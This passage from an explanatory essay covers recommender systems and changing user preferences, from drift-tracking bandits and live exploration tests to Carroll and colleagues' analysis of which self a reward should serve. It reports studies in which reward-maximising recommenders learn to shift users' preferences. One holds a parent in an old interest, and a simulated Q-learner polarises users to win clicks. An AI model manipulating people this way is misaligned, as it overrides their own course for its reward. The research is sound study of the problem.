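If she changes eight times as much in the same period, the worst-case loss doubles. Besbes and colleagues reach their rate with a policy that at fixed intervals discards everything it has learned, and for this user the intervals should be a quarter as long. A service can also reduce K by learning about a few broad topics before narrow ones, so that it has fewer things to re-test each time she changes.

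In simulations with two arms and a fixed budget for changes in reward, regret grew roughly as T^0.70, close to the predicted T^0.67. When the budget grew as √T, regret grew as T^0.92, faster than the predicted T^0.83. Frequent change may therefore increase regret more over realistic periods than the theory predicts.

The formula describes the worst case, and Ana's single change is much easier to handle. But Besbes and colleagues' policy needs V in advance to set the restart interval, and no service knows how much a particular user will change. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) accounts for the noise in rewards and proves much tighter bounds when the budgets are small, with regret of order T^(1/4) in one example. Those bounds are also for policies that are given the budgets in advance.

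In all these models, the change comes from outside, as it does when a child starts school. Hwang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics*, study users who are changed by the recommendations. In their model, each recommendation shifts a hidden state that affects later rewards, and its influence fades over time. Their algorithm learns from short blocks of recommendations. It learns faster than an earlier method for the same model, with regret of order √T instead of T^(2/3). But it succeeds by moving the user into states that produce more reward, so it has an influence incentive.

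### Boredom or a lasting change

A drop in clicks may only mean that Ana has had enough for now. Warlop, Lazaric and Mary, in *Fighting Boredom in Recommender Systems with Linear Reinforcement Learning* (2018), model this with a measure they call recency. Each of the last w recommendations adds to a topic's recency if it was about that topic, and older ones add less:

recency = Σ 1/j, over those of the last w recommendations, counted back from j = 1, that were about the topic

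If Ana's last ten videos were about gardening, gardening's recency is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10 = 2.93. If gardening alternated with another topic and the most recent video was about that other topic, gardening's recency is 1.14. The expected rating is a polynomial in recency, with separate coefficients for each topic.

The researchers fitted the model to 100,000 film ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. Average ratings for comedies, action films and thrillers fell as recency rose. Ratings for dramas rose at first and fell only after people had seen a lot of them. A fifth-degree polynomial explained between 81% and 91% of the variation in the averages, depending on the genre. But MovieLens records when people enter a rating, not when they watch the film, so someone who enters her favourite thrillers first and the mediocre ones later would look bored with thrillers even if she wasn't.

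When the model includes boredom, the best policy sometimes recommends a less attractive topic so that the user's interest in the favourite can recover. Warlop and colleagues tested this in a simulator built from 15 days of advertising data from the company Criteo, in which users had seen two recommendation methods, A and B, at varying frequencies. Always using B brought 46% more clicks than always using A. By the end of the test, their algorithm had learned to alternate the two and was getting about 76% more clicks than always using A. Nobody ran the learned policy on real users. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, a 2020 paper with a similar model, proves that when interest in every option fades and recovers in the same way, the best policy is to rotate through them.

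Warlop and colleagues explicitly set aside lasting preference change as a separate problem. In their model, infant care would regain its appeal after a rest, so the service would keep coming back to it. With windows or discounts, the service would make the opposite mistake and treat a passing dip as a lasting change.

The service can distinguish boredom from a lasting change by pausing the topic. It stops showing Ana infant care videos for a few weeks, then mixes 20 of them in with other topics over several days. If she was only bored and her click rate has returned to 0.50, she should click about 10. If her interest has fallen to 0.20, she should click about 4. If the service counts seven or more clicks as boredom, it will mistake boredom for a lasting change about 6% of the time, and a lasting change for boredom about 9% of the time. That is accurate enough to decide what to put on her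 page, as long as the service keeps the old data in case the decision is wrong.

### Evidence from live services

The largest live tests of exploration come from Google. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a test on a short-video platform with billions of users. The treatment group had slots reserved for videos that were new or had received few reactions, while the control group had none.

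An ordinary A/B test can't measure how exploration affects the catalogue, because once the treatment group discovers a good video, the system recommends it to the control group too. The researchers therefore divided both the users and the videos, so that neither group could see the other's videos. For example, 5% of users would explore 5% of the videos. The researchers then counted the videos that received a given number of positive reactions after the system stopped giving them special treatment.

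| Positive reactions | Time allowed | More videos reaching it with exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

Exploration thus increased the number of popular videos the platform found by about half, and Su and colleagues report that a larger pool of these videos improves users' long-term experience. But the system explored videos rather than users' interests. It chose new videos partly for their similarity to what users had already watched, so Ana might have received new videos about babies and still none about gardening.

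Su and colleagues also warn that ordinary A/B tests of exploration often find neutral or even negative effects on engagement. Test length matters too. Ana needs 21 gardening trials, so at one a day, a seven-day test would end after 7 and measure the engagement lost to exploring before the benefit appeared.

Exploration can still do well in a short test. *DEGR* (2026) describes a system that re-orders items on the home page of JD, a Chinese online shop. In a seven-day test, the system raised the shop's click-through measure by 1.22%, compared with 0.72% for a version without the rule that keeps exploratory items varied. This suggests that the choice of items to explore matters, as the Taobao team found when showing people more unfamiliar products brought no significant gain. But a week is too short to show whether anyone developed a lasting interest.

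People also want only a limited amount of novelty. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) points out that most methods set one level of exploration for everybody and assume that more is better until performance drops sharply. It studies when further novelty stops being useful to the user, which can happen before that drop. A service could explore more for Ana in the weeks after her searches change and less once her new interests are clear.

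### Predicting the next stage of life

Some changes are predictable, and a service could avoid the lag altogether by anticipating them. Online shops have done this for parents, whose purchases change with the child's age. Someone who buys newborn nappies in January will probably need a larger size by spring and solid food by summer. Ana's service could estimate her child's age from when she started watching videos about newborns, and begin reducing the weight of her infant-care history before the child starts school.

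The service could infer from the prediction that infant care is likely to matter less to Ana, and perhaps that she will want videos about school lunches, but not that she has taken up gardening. The prediction could also be wrong about the child if Ana watched those first videos to help her sister.

The greatest harm comes when someone's life doesn't go as expected, as when nursery advertisements follow a miscarriage. A model that better predicts what usually happens can make this worse, because it assigns a higher probability to the usual next event. Suppose a shop predicts a birth next month for 10,000 customers and is right about 9,800 of them. Some of the other 200 may have lost a baby, but the shop's sales figures will still improve because so few customers hardly affect the average.

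Even a correct prediction can be unwelcome if the service acts on it too strongly. The 404 Media article *I Almost Lost My Mind in the Bridal Algorithm* is a first-person account of planning a 2026 wedding amid constant, aggressive wedding content, which made the writer feel she was losing sight of what mattered. One account can't establish how common this is, but she writes that she is far from alone.

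A service can use a predicted life stage to decide which topics to try first, without filling the page with them. In the earlier arithmetic, narrowing twenty candidate interests to one or two would save Ana more than a year. If she ignores the first few trials, the service should stop. It shouldn't run trials at all on subjects such as pregnancy, where a single wrong guess can hurt. People whose lives no longer follow the predicted path also need a way to reset the topic themselves.

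### Keeping old interests in reserve

Forgetting old data works badly when an interest comes back. Suppose Ana clicks 60% of the gardening videos she is shown from April to September and 10% from October to March. By the end of winter, her last 200 gardening showings all date from the cold months, so the window gives an average of 0.10. If the system correctly estimates her click rate for infant care at 0.20, gardening needs 41 more showings to overtake it. At one a day from 1 April, that takes until the second week of May, and the delay recurs every year.

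A lifetime average doesn't solve this either. If the service showed her gardening equally often all year, the average would be 0.35, which is too low in summer and too high in winter. The service has to compare this April with last April, so it needs several years of data. Long histories also help with interests that return at irregular times. If Ana has a second child, the service can tell from her old viewing which presenters and subjects she found useful the first time.

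One compromise combines a short memory with a long one. If the estimate gives 80% of its weight to the last 200 showings and 20% to the lifetime average, gardening overtakes infant care after 160 showings instead of 134, but the estimate is steadier. This method also risks the relapse described earlier, in which a single teething video brings back a page of them, so the service should wait for several clicks before it revives an old interest.

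Recent research models use a similar design. *Drift-Aware Multimodal User Representation Learning* (2026) uses one network for a person's recent posts, another for a much longer history and a third for the profile. It combines their outputs and passes the result to several "experts", each trained on people with a particular main interest, using only the few that fit the person best. For someone like Ana, such a model could switch experts without erasing what it had learned about babies.

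The researchers trained the model on 14,015 users of X and about 7.7 million posts, and report that it predicts interests and interactions better than earlier models. However, the interest labels came from a language model, which labelled posts in groups of 30, with up to two earlier groups as context. This makes the labels more consistent, but it may hide the sudden changes in interest that matter most here.

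*Continual Graph Memory for Adaptive Recommendation under Intent Drift* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps the model's parameters fixed and updates two memories instead. A fast memory records lessons from recent successes and failures. A slow memory stores relations between items and topics, and the system changes it only if the change has enough support and doesn't conflict with what is already stored. On a MovieLens dataset, the correct film was among the system's top five candidates 59.4% of the time, compared with 47.5% for an earlier system.

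That test was easier than Ana's situation in two ways. The correct film was always among the candidates, but her service may not have selected any gardening videos to rank. The system was also given the correct film after each attempt, even if it had ranked that film last, whereas a live service gets only Ana's reactions to the videos it shows her.

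## Choosing which version of the user the reward should serve

Suppose Ana's service could detect any change in her within a day and predict her reaction to every video. It would have an accurate record of what she wanted when her child was a baby and what she wants now. But the reward adds up value over months or years, so someone would still have to decide which of these preferences to use in the sum.

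Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and so tells her AI assistant to refuse any request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. The assistant has a perfect record of both wishes, but that record doesn't determine whether it should place the order. The assistant can also affect what she wishes for. If its reward is her future satisfaction, it may get more reward by soothing her worries about her health than by urging her to eat well. Alice could end up sincerely content with a life that would have horrified her at the start.

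### A model of someone whose judgement changes

The standard way to write down a reinforcement learning problem, the Markov decision process, has a single reward function that never changes. Carroll and colleagues extend it to a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, which has a separate reward function for every condition the person can be in. It has five parts:

⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

- **S** is the set of situations outside the person. For Ana, it can simply be the number of videos the service has shown her so far.
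- **Θ** is the set of conditions the person herself can be in, which covers her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each one is a θ.
- **A** is the set of actions, here the videos that the service can show.
- **T** gives the probability of each next situation and each next θ, given the present ones and the action. The action can therefore change the person.
- **R_θ** is the value that the person in condition θ puts on an action, including actions that take place while she is in some other condition.

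Each recommendation can have more than one value because Ana can judge it at different points in her life. While she has a newborn, she can have a view about the videos she will see in five years, and she can later judge the ones she saw with the newborn.

A policy is optimal for a given θ if it maximises the expected sum of R_θ over all steps. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal for every θ the person could reach.

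Treating θ as part of the situation and writing a single reward function that depends on it doesn't avoid the problem, because the function still needs a rule for which θ to use when scoring the video at step three. The obvious rule is to use the θ she has at step three, but there are other candidates.

The values a user assigns before and after a change aren't always enough to settle an ambiguous case. In one of the paper's examples, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He now values conspiracy videos at −100 and a page without them at 10, but once converted he would value them at 100 and −100 respectively. In another example, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to get off the sofa. When she is tired, she values a nudge at −100 and peace and quiet at 10, but once energised she values them at 100 and −100. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana,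 but no formula that uses only these numbers can give both answers, because the two problems are mathematically identical.

### Four steps with Ana

Ana's case is simple enough to work out by hand. The service makes four recommendations. After step two her child starts school and her interests change, unless the service interferes. It can show her an infant-care video, a gardening video or a nostalgic compilation of the baby videos she once saved. If she sees the compilation at step two, it revives her old interest and she doesn't change. The two Anas value the videos as follows:

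| | Infant care | Compilation | Gardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Ana | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Later Ana | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Here are four plans the service could follow:

| Plan | What Ana experiences | Judged by the earlier Ana | Judged by the later Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant care twice, then gardening twice | 10 + 10 + 8 + 8 = 36 | 20 | 16 |
| Infant care throughout | 10 + 10 + 0 + 0 = 20 | 40 | 0 |
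| Infant care, compilation, infant care twice | 10 + 9 + 10 + 10 = 39 | 39 | 0 |
| Gardening throughout | 0 + 0 + 8 + 8 = 16 | 0 | 32 |

The best plan for the earlier Ana is infant care throughout, and the best plan for the later Ana is gardening throughout, so the problem is normatively ambiguous. Serving each self in turn scores 36 and seems like the sensible answer.

But a system that maximises the sum of Ana's reactions, each taken at the moment it occurs, can score higher by showing the compilation. It loses one point at step two, because Ana would have preferred an ordinary infant-care video. It then gains two points at each remaining step, because infant care is worth 10 to Ana if she hasn't changed and gardening is worth 8 if she has. The total is 39, and she stays in the old stage. The policy will include the compilation without any engineer intending it, provided the service tries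 it on enough parents and training favours whatever raises the total.

This is an influence incentive. Carroll and colleagues define a policy as influencing a person if her θ develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. The incentive exists if every optimal policy influences her. Because the definition includes accidental side effects, the system can have this incentive without representing Ana's preferences at all.

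### What engagement and reward models aim at

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement already use the moment-by-moment objective, which they call real-time reward. This keeps the reward up to date, but it also gives the recommender an incentive to change users in ways that increase their later clicks.

In reward modelling, by contrast, developers collect people's judgements, train a model to predict them, and then train the system to maximise the model's output. If they collect the judgements only once, the system keeps serving users as they were at the time. Suppose Ana's service learned its reward from a survey she answered when she had a newborn. It would show her infant care throughout and record a score of 40, while Ana herself would get 20. Carroll and colleagues present this as one possible interpretation of reward modelling, since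 a real company may update its model or combine it with recent behaviour.

The result can be reward lock-in, in which the system entrenches the preferences a person had when the reward was learned. In the four-step example, the system gains nothing by keeping Ana's preferences from changing, because infant care scores 40 whether or not she still likes it. But suppose the reward counts only videos she watches, and Ana closes every infant-care video after her preferences change. Showing infant care throughout then scores 20, while the plan with the compilation still scores 39, so the system scores higher if her preferences never change. Retraining the reward model may not fix this, since by then she would again report that she likes infant care.

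The same thing could happen in a cooperative cooking game that the paper describes. A human player cares about the score but also prefers carrying plates to carrying onions, and doing either job makes her like it more. A robot that maximises her initial preferences has reason to stop her from putting an onion in a pot, even when the onion would raise the score, because she might start to enjoy the job. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a robot that maximises real-time reward has reason to make her like carrying onions, which it could do by blocking the plates until she took up that job.

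Serving the initial self can also change a person in the opposite direction. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that optimises for his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, where he experiences a reward of −10 at every step. Carroll and colleagues show that such losses can be arbitrarily large.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion about a proposed way to prevent manipulation. The system would first learn a model of a user's preferences, then be rewarded for the engagement that this model predicts instead of her actual engagement. It would then gain nothing by changing her preferences. But if she developed an interest in politics on her own, the system would keep showing her little political content because its model of her would be out of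 date. For Ana, this would bring back the original complaint.

### Eight possible objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Two of them, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, are their own. The last column of the table below gives the plan each objective would lead to in the four-step example, assuming that "doing nothing" means showing Ana no videos, which both Anas value at 0.

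| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness | Plan for Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | At each step, the person as she is then | Often makes it profitable to change her | Compilation at step two |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end, for every step | Any influence is acceptable if she approves afterwards | Compilation at step two |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start, for every step | Lock-in, and possibly a miserable later self | Infant care throughout |
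| Natural shifts reward | At each step, the person she would have been without the system | Can't help her improve on her natural course, and may still influence her | Infant care, then gardening |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person as she is then, with any policy that alters her natural course ruled out | May allow little beyond doing nothing | Infant care, then gardening |
| Myopic reward | The person as she is now, for the next step only | Can still influence her, and plans badly | Infant care, then gardening |
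| Privileged reward | One θ that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can push her away from it | Infant care or gardening throughout |
| ParetoUD | Every θ, each of which must find the policy at least as good as doing nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies | Any mix of infant care and gardening |

Final reward leads to the same choice as real-time reward, but for a different reason. The system can choose which version of Ana scores its plan. If Ana changes, she will look back as a gardener, and the best score available is 32, for gardening throughout. If the compilation stops her changing, she will look back as the earlier Ana and give that plan 39.

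ParetoUD stands for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable. A policy is unambiguously desirable if no version of the person would rather the system did nothing. It is Pareto-efficient if no other unambiguously desirable policy is better for one version without being worse for another. The rule excludes the compilation, because an infant-care video is better for the earlier Ana and no worse for the later one. But it doesn't distinguish a good order from a bad one. Gardening twice followed by infant care twice scores 20 with the earlier Ana and 16 with the later one, the same as the sensible plan, but Ana would experience it as worth nothing.

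The rule also depends heavily on what counts as doing nothing. Suppose doing nothing means showing an ordinary page of popular videos that both Anas value at 5 per step, or 20 in total. Then no combination of infant care and gardening satisfies both Anas, and the service has to keep showing the ordinary page.

Three of the objectives adapt when Ana's interests shift from babies to gardening, but her example makes them look better than they are. Carroll and colleagues tried all eight objectives on five small examples, including Bob, Diana and Derek, and rated the resulting behaviour. Only constrained real-time reward was at least roughly acceptable in every example, and it did so by taking the default action each time. A service whose whole purpose is to recommend things can't adopt that as a general policy. The constraint causes no trouble in Ana's case because showing her gardening videos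 after she has changed doesn't divert her from how she would have developed anyway.

### Planning further ahead, or less far

In Ana's example, a service can remove the incentive to influence her by not planning ahead. At step two, a system that considers only her next reaction recommends an infant-care video, which scores 10, over the compilation, which scores 9, and so lets her change. A system that looks two steps ahead recommends the compilation, because 9 + 10 = 19 is more than 10 + 8 = 18, and so keeps her from changing.

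A short horizon stops working if the compilation is worth 11 to her instead of 9. The short-sighted system then shows it because it is the most appealing video available, and this revives the interest that was about to fade. A short horizon prevents influence that requires giving up reward early on, but not influence that raises the reward immediately.

A longer horizon may help if the harm eventually lowers the reward. Suppose the horizon grows from four steps to ten. If Ana's revived interest fades and is worth only 3 per step from step five, holding her back earns 39 + 18 = 57, compared with 36 + 48 = 84 for letting her change, so the incentive to hold her back disappears. If the revived interest keeps its full value of 10 per step, holding her back earns 99 against 84, and the incentive is stronger than before. The outcome depends on Ana, and the engineer who sets the horizon doesn't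 know in advance which will happen.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for a finite, deterministic model of a person who changes only if the system changes her, and who never changes back. If the best average reward per step is higher after the change than without it, then beyond some horizon every policy that maximises real-time reward will change her. This is because the loss from making the change occurs only once, while the gain recurs at every step. In Bob's example, the first conspiracy video has a reward of −100, and three steps are enough to recover the loss.

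The incentive to influence users doesn't always rise or fall steadily with the horizon. In a toy problem in the paper's appendix, influence is impossible with a horizon of one step, possible but unprofitable from two, profitable from six, and unprofitable again from sixteen. A real service can also influence users in many ways at once. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, which attracts clicks but erodes trust over time. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same change could let a system find habit-forming sequences of recommendations that it couldn't have found before.

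It is also not always clear how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a recommender always picks the video that it predicts will lead to the most watch time over the whole session, and its engineers retrain the prediction model on data collected since the last version went live. The system chooses only the next video each time, but the session's watch time also depends on the videos that follow, so repeated retraining improves the policy over the whole session. If the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up with the same policy that reinforcement learning would have produced. To find the effective horizon, an auditor should check the longest period covered by any metric in the reward, not whether the company says it uses reinforcement learning.

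### Estimating the shift before launch

If no horizon is safe, a company could try to predict how a new policy would change its users and penalise the changes it doesn't trust. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested this on simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly.

Each simulated user's preferences were a direction on a circle. All the users began near 130 degrees, saw a list of items at each of ten steps, and usually chose items close to their own direction. Between steps, their preferences shifted towards ones that the expected recommendations would satisfy more easily. The researchers made users more predictable around 80 and 270 degrees. A recommender gets more engagement from predictable users, so it could increase engagement by moving users towards those directions.

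The researchers then trained a neural network, without using the true rules, on 7,500 histories of what users had seen and chosen. The network estimated each user's preferences at the next step, and a fixed formula converted these into predicted choices. Its estimates were almost as good as those of a method given the exact rules for how users changed, even when the formula was somewhat wrong. It could also predict how preferences would develop under a recommender that was not used to generate the training data.

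To decide which changes to trust, the researchers compared the user's preferences with her initial ones and with her "natural" ones, meaning those she would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random. The penalised systems maximised an equally weighted sum of three scores: the value of the chosen items to the user as she had become, as she had been at the start, and as she would have been with random recommendations.

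| System | Value to the user as she became | Value to her initial self | Value to her natural self |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-term system drove users towards a single spot on the circle, and the short-sighted system did the same to a lesser degree. With the penalty, the long-term system kept users much closer to both comparisons but lost about 30% of its engagement. The paper calls this loss slight, though few companies would agree. The penalised systems had been trained on the other two scores, so their improvement on those scores is less surprising than it looks.

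These figures come from systems trained on the simulated users themselves. A company would have to train and test on estimated users, which Carroll and colleagues also tried. The estimates ranked the systems in the right order but overrated the unpenalised long-term system. The estimated value of its items to the natural self was 2.05, but the true value was −1.09. A company could therefore use such estimates to compare two policies, but a positive score would not prove that a policy is harmless.

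The equal weights would serve Ana badly if she would also change after step two with a random recommender. Showing her infant care and then gardening scores 36 for the Ana she becomes, 20 for the initial Ana and 36 for the natural one, a total of 92. Holding her back with the compilation scores 39 + 39 + 19 = 97. The term for initial preferences, meant to discourage manipulation, rewards the service for keeping her as she was. Without that term, the first option scores 72 and the second 58. A penalty for users like Ana should therefore compare them with how they would have changed anyway, not with how they started.

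Estimating that course is difficult. A random page only approximates having no recommender, because its contents still affect people. The simulated users also had no lives outside the service, so none of their changes came from events like a child starting school. The researchers acknowledge that real people change in more complicated ways, that their method needs a rule linking preferences to choices, and that they chose a setting in which a long-term system would act on its incentive to shift users. The experiment shows that the method can work, but not how often real recommenders shift people in this way.

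### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans studied one form of influence, user tampering, in more detail. They draw the recommendation problem as a diagram of causes and effects and look for paths from the system's action to its reward. One path goes directly through what the user does next, as designers intend. Another goes through the user's preferences. The recommendation changes what she wants, which changes what she clicks on later and increases the system's reward. User tampering is "learnable" if the system can increase its reward through this second path. It happens if the system's policy differs from the one it would have learned if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

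They built a simulation to see whether a standard algorithm would learn it. The system made 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and received one point per click. There were five types of user. The "strong left" user, for example, initially clicked on 40% of left-wing items and 10% of the others. When left- or right-leaning users saw an item from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on items from their own side rose, up to a maximum of 75%. This rule roughly follows research findings that exposure to opposing views on social media can make people more polarised.

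Tampering could get the system more clicks. If the strong-left user sees only left-wing items, the expected total is 12 clicks. Suppose that each right-wing item raises her left-wing click rate by a tenth (a made-up figure). Seven right-wing items would bring in 0.7 clicks and push that rate to its maximum. The remaining 23 items, all left-wing, would bring in about 17 more, for a total of roughly 18.

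The algorithm was Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of every action in every situation. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose its simple form because, unlike the versions that use neural networks, it provably converges to the best policy. With left- and right-leaning users, it learned a three-phase strategy. It tested what the user liked for roughly the first quarter of the session, showed mostly items from the side she opposed in the second quarter, and showed items from her own side in the second half. Centrist users didn't respond to opposing content as left- and right-leaning users did, and the system gave them what they preferred. The system also used the three phases on four types of user that were not in its training data.

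A much cruder method did about as well. It recommended at random for the first ten items and then stuck with whichever source had the best average. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the algorithm kept converging on the harmful policy when a safer one would have earned nearly as much. But the result also suggests that a company might be able to prohibit tampering without losing much engagement, at least in a setting this simple.

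In the simulation, users could change during a session only through one route of influence, which the researchers had built in. An algorithm that finds the best policy was likely to use it. The researchers list outside changes, more complicated preferences and longer sessions as future work. Ana's problem involves all three, so the result is a warning about what long-term optimisation can learn, but it isn't evidence that such optimisation explains her page.

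### Past, future and present selves

Philosophers disagree about how much authority a person's past and future wishes have over her present ones. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit considers someone who once wanted above all to be a poet but no longer does. His wish was not conditional on his continuing to have it. Most people would say he has no reason to write poems now, but Parfit points out that this is awkward for anyone who believes that a rational person should be neutral about time. If a person ought to give weight to wishes she will have in ten years, it isn't obvious why she should ignore the wishes she had ten years ago.

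But people often drop a wish because they have changed their minds about what is worthwhile, and then the wish has lost its basis. If a user's old wishes always kept their authority, changing her mind would have no effect. It also matters whether the wish was conditional. Ana wanted infant-care videos because she had an infant, so that wish ended when its reason did. Alice's instruction about unhealthy food was meant for the moment when she would want something else. A service has good grounds to give more weight to a restriction that someone deliberately set for her later self than to a topic she used to watch.

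In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a group deciding together. He proposes taking a weighted average of their valuations and choosing the option with the highest expected value on that average. No single self gets a veto, and a person can care more about some of her selves than about others.

The average requires a common scale, which may not exist. If the numbers in Ana's example are minutes watched, the earlier Ana's 10 and the later Ana's 8 may show only that she used to be awake at night with a baby. The outcome depends on how these numbers compare, because holding her back no longer raises the average once gardening is worth more than 9.5. Carroll and colleagues give an extreme example. To a person in her ordinary condition, doing nothing is worth 5 and influence is worth 0, while in her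 altered condition they are worth 25 and 20. Both versions of her prefer the system to do nothing. Maximising real-time reward still means choosing influence at every step but the last, because the altered self rates everything higher.

Asking the selves for better scores doesn't solve this. If the original Bob knew how the system would add up the scores, he could exaggerate his dislike of conspiracy videos until converting him no longer raised the total. The converted Bob could then exaggerate in the other direction, and this could go on indefinitely. Equal weights are also a problem. If each Ana judges all four steps and counts equally, infant care throughout averages 20, while following her changing interests averages only 18. Following her would come out ahead only if the weights changed from step to step, or if the earlier Ana cared that the later one gets what she wants at the time.

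The case for deferring to the present self is more practical. She is the one watching, the service can ask her, and she has a right to change her mind without her past self's permission. Deferring to her is also different from maximising real-time reward. At step two, Ana prefers an ordinary infant-care video to the compilation, by 10 to 9. A system that maximises real-time reward overrides that preference and shows her the compilation for a higher total later.

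The user's present self may be a product of the recommendations, which is a reason not to defer to it. After his conversion, Bob would sincerely ask for more conspiracy videos, and a service that obeyed him would be acting on a preference it had helped create. The present self may also be tired or impulsive, like Diana on the sofa. If she has left no instruction for such moments, the service would have to guess which of her moods to trust, and it might well pick the one that leads to more viewing.

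These objections have little force in Ana's case. The service didn't cause her child to start school, and she would have turned away from infant care whatever it had shown her, so it should adapt to her new interests. It would need to be more careful if her new interest had appeared only after weeks of heavy promotion, with no sign of it in her searches or among similar users who hadn't seen the same videos. Her clicks alone would then be poor evidence that she endorses the change, and the service should ask her before building her page around it.

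## Building a reward that adjusts between revisions

To adapt to Ana's interest in gardening, her service needs a reward that values gardening videos correctly for her. Engineers could raise the weight on likes by hand, but that would also change the ranking for parents of newborns, and users change at different times. Instead, they can let part of the reward adjust automatically. People set a fixed purpose for the reward, such as recommending things that users will still be glad of in two months. Software then keeps re-estimating how strongly each click, minute watched or like indicates that a recommendation serves that purpose.

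Spotify, Netflix and Pinterest have each built a reward that adjusts between revisions. Spotify predicts a delayed outcome from early signals, Netflix weights behaviours by their link with long-term satisfaction, and Pinterest picks new weights for every request.

### Predicting sixty days from ten

Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people keep listening to. The system that Maystre and colleagues built ranks podcasts a user hasn't tried by multiplying two predictions:

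score = chance of a first listen × expected days of listening in the next 60, given a first listen

They call the two factors "clickiness" and "stickiness". Stickiness takes 60 days to observe, so the system gave every new podcast the same default value. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) shorten the wait by using each day's listening data as it comes in.

The method is a Bayesian filter, which starts with a belief and revises it as evidence arrives. For each podcast, the belief covers the share of new listeners who play it on each of the 60 days from their first listen. The starting belief, or prior, comes from earlier podcasts and includes the correlations between days. If podcasts that bring people back on day 5 usually also bring them back on day 40, a high share on day 5 raises the forecast for day 40. The filter adds up the 60 forecasts to get the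 expected total and tracks how uncertain that total is.

A simplified version with made-up figures needs only two numbers per podcast. Suppose listeners to past podcasts came back on 2 of the first 10 days and 6 of the first 60, on average. Podcasts differ from these averages with standard deviations of 0.5 and 2 days, and the correlation between the two figures is 0.8. A new gardening podcast's listeners average 3 days in the first ten. If there are thousands of them, the expected total is

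6 + 0.8 × (2/0.5) × (3 − 2) = 9.2 days

and the standard deviation of the belief falls from 2 days to 1.2. With only 16 listeners, whose individual figures have a standard deviation of 2 days, the average of 3 is less reliable. The filter then moves only half as far, to 7.6 days, with a standard deviation of about 1.65.

The system again explores by Thompson sampling, now drawing a 60-day total for each podcast. Against a well-known podcast with a total of 8 days, the new one, at 7.6, wins about 40% of the draws. It therefore gets many chances while its estimate is uncertain, and fewer if users later listen less than expected.

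Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the expected loss from recommending the wrong podcasts. Early signals lower this limit in proportion to the uncertainty they remove. In the example with thousands of listeners, the limit falls to 1.2/2, or 60%, of its value without early signals, before any 60-day totals are available.

The team fitted the prior to 200 podcasts from late 2021 and tested it on 200 from early 2022. Forecasts were fairly accurate after ten days. In simulations that replayed real listening records, the filter with Thompson sampling did almost as well as a hypothetical system given all 60 days of data at once. A system that used only whether people came back the next day kept making serious mistakes. In another simulation, where a new podcast replaced the oldest every day, the filter lost less than half as much as either the next-day system or one that waited for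 full results.

When the researchers replaced the fitted prior with an uninformative one, the advantage disappeared. Most of the benefit therefore comes from data on how earlier listeners responded to earlier podcasts, and it depends on new listeners behaving similarly.

Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test with hundreds of millions of users, on a home-page shelf of podcasts new to each user. The control group kept the older method, which learned only from completed 60-day periods.

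| Change with the filter | Recently released podcasts | All podcasts on the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Times shown | +2.15% | −0.02% |
| First listens per showing | Nearly +30% | Slightly lower |
| Days of listening over 60 days, per showing | Over +50% | +7% |
| Minutes of listening over 60 days, per showing | Over +50% | Over +10% |

The live version ranked podcasts by the average of each belief and made no random draws, because exploration wasn't a priority for the teams running the test. The results are strong evidence for the filter, but the evidence for the exploration rule comes only from simulations.

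The filter assumes that people who get the same recommendation at different times will respond alike, apart from chance. That is reasonable for a new podcast over a few weeks, but not for Ana over six years. The live system does tailor its forecasts to each user, using a list of numbers from another model that describes the user's tastes. But if Ana's numbers still describe a new parent, the service will quickly learn which new podcasts suit new parents, rather than which ones suit her now.

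### Weighting behaviours by what tends to follow them

Netflix keeps the idea of a long-term purpose but applies it to many behaviours at once. *Reward innovation for long-term member satisfaction* (Tang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) presented early work on this. *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) described a problem with such rewards. A new model can score higher on the proxy, the measurable stand-in for satisfaction, and still leave members less satisfied in the long run. Netflix then has to refine the proxy.

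The current version appears in two papers from 2026. Li, Houthooft and colleagues (2026), in *GenRec*, describe a ranker built on a large language model. Separate reward models estimate from past data how strongly each kind of engagement goes with later outcomes, such as coming back to Netflix or exploring more of the catalogue. Each training example then gets a weight, and the ranker's error on that example counts in proportion:

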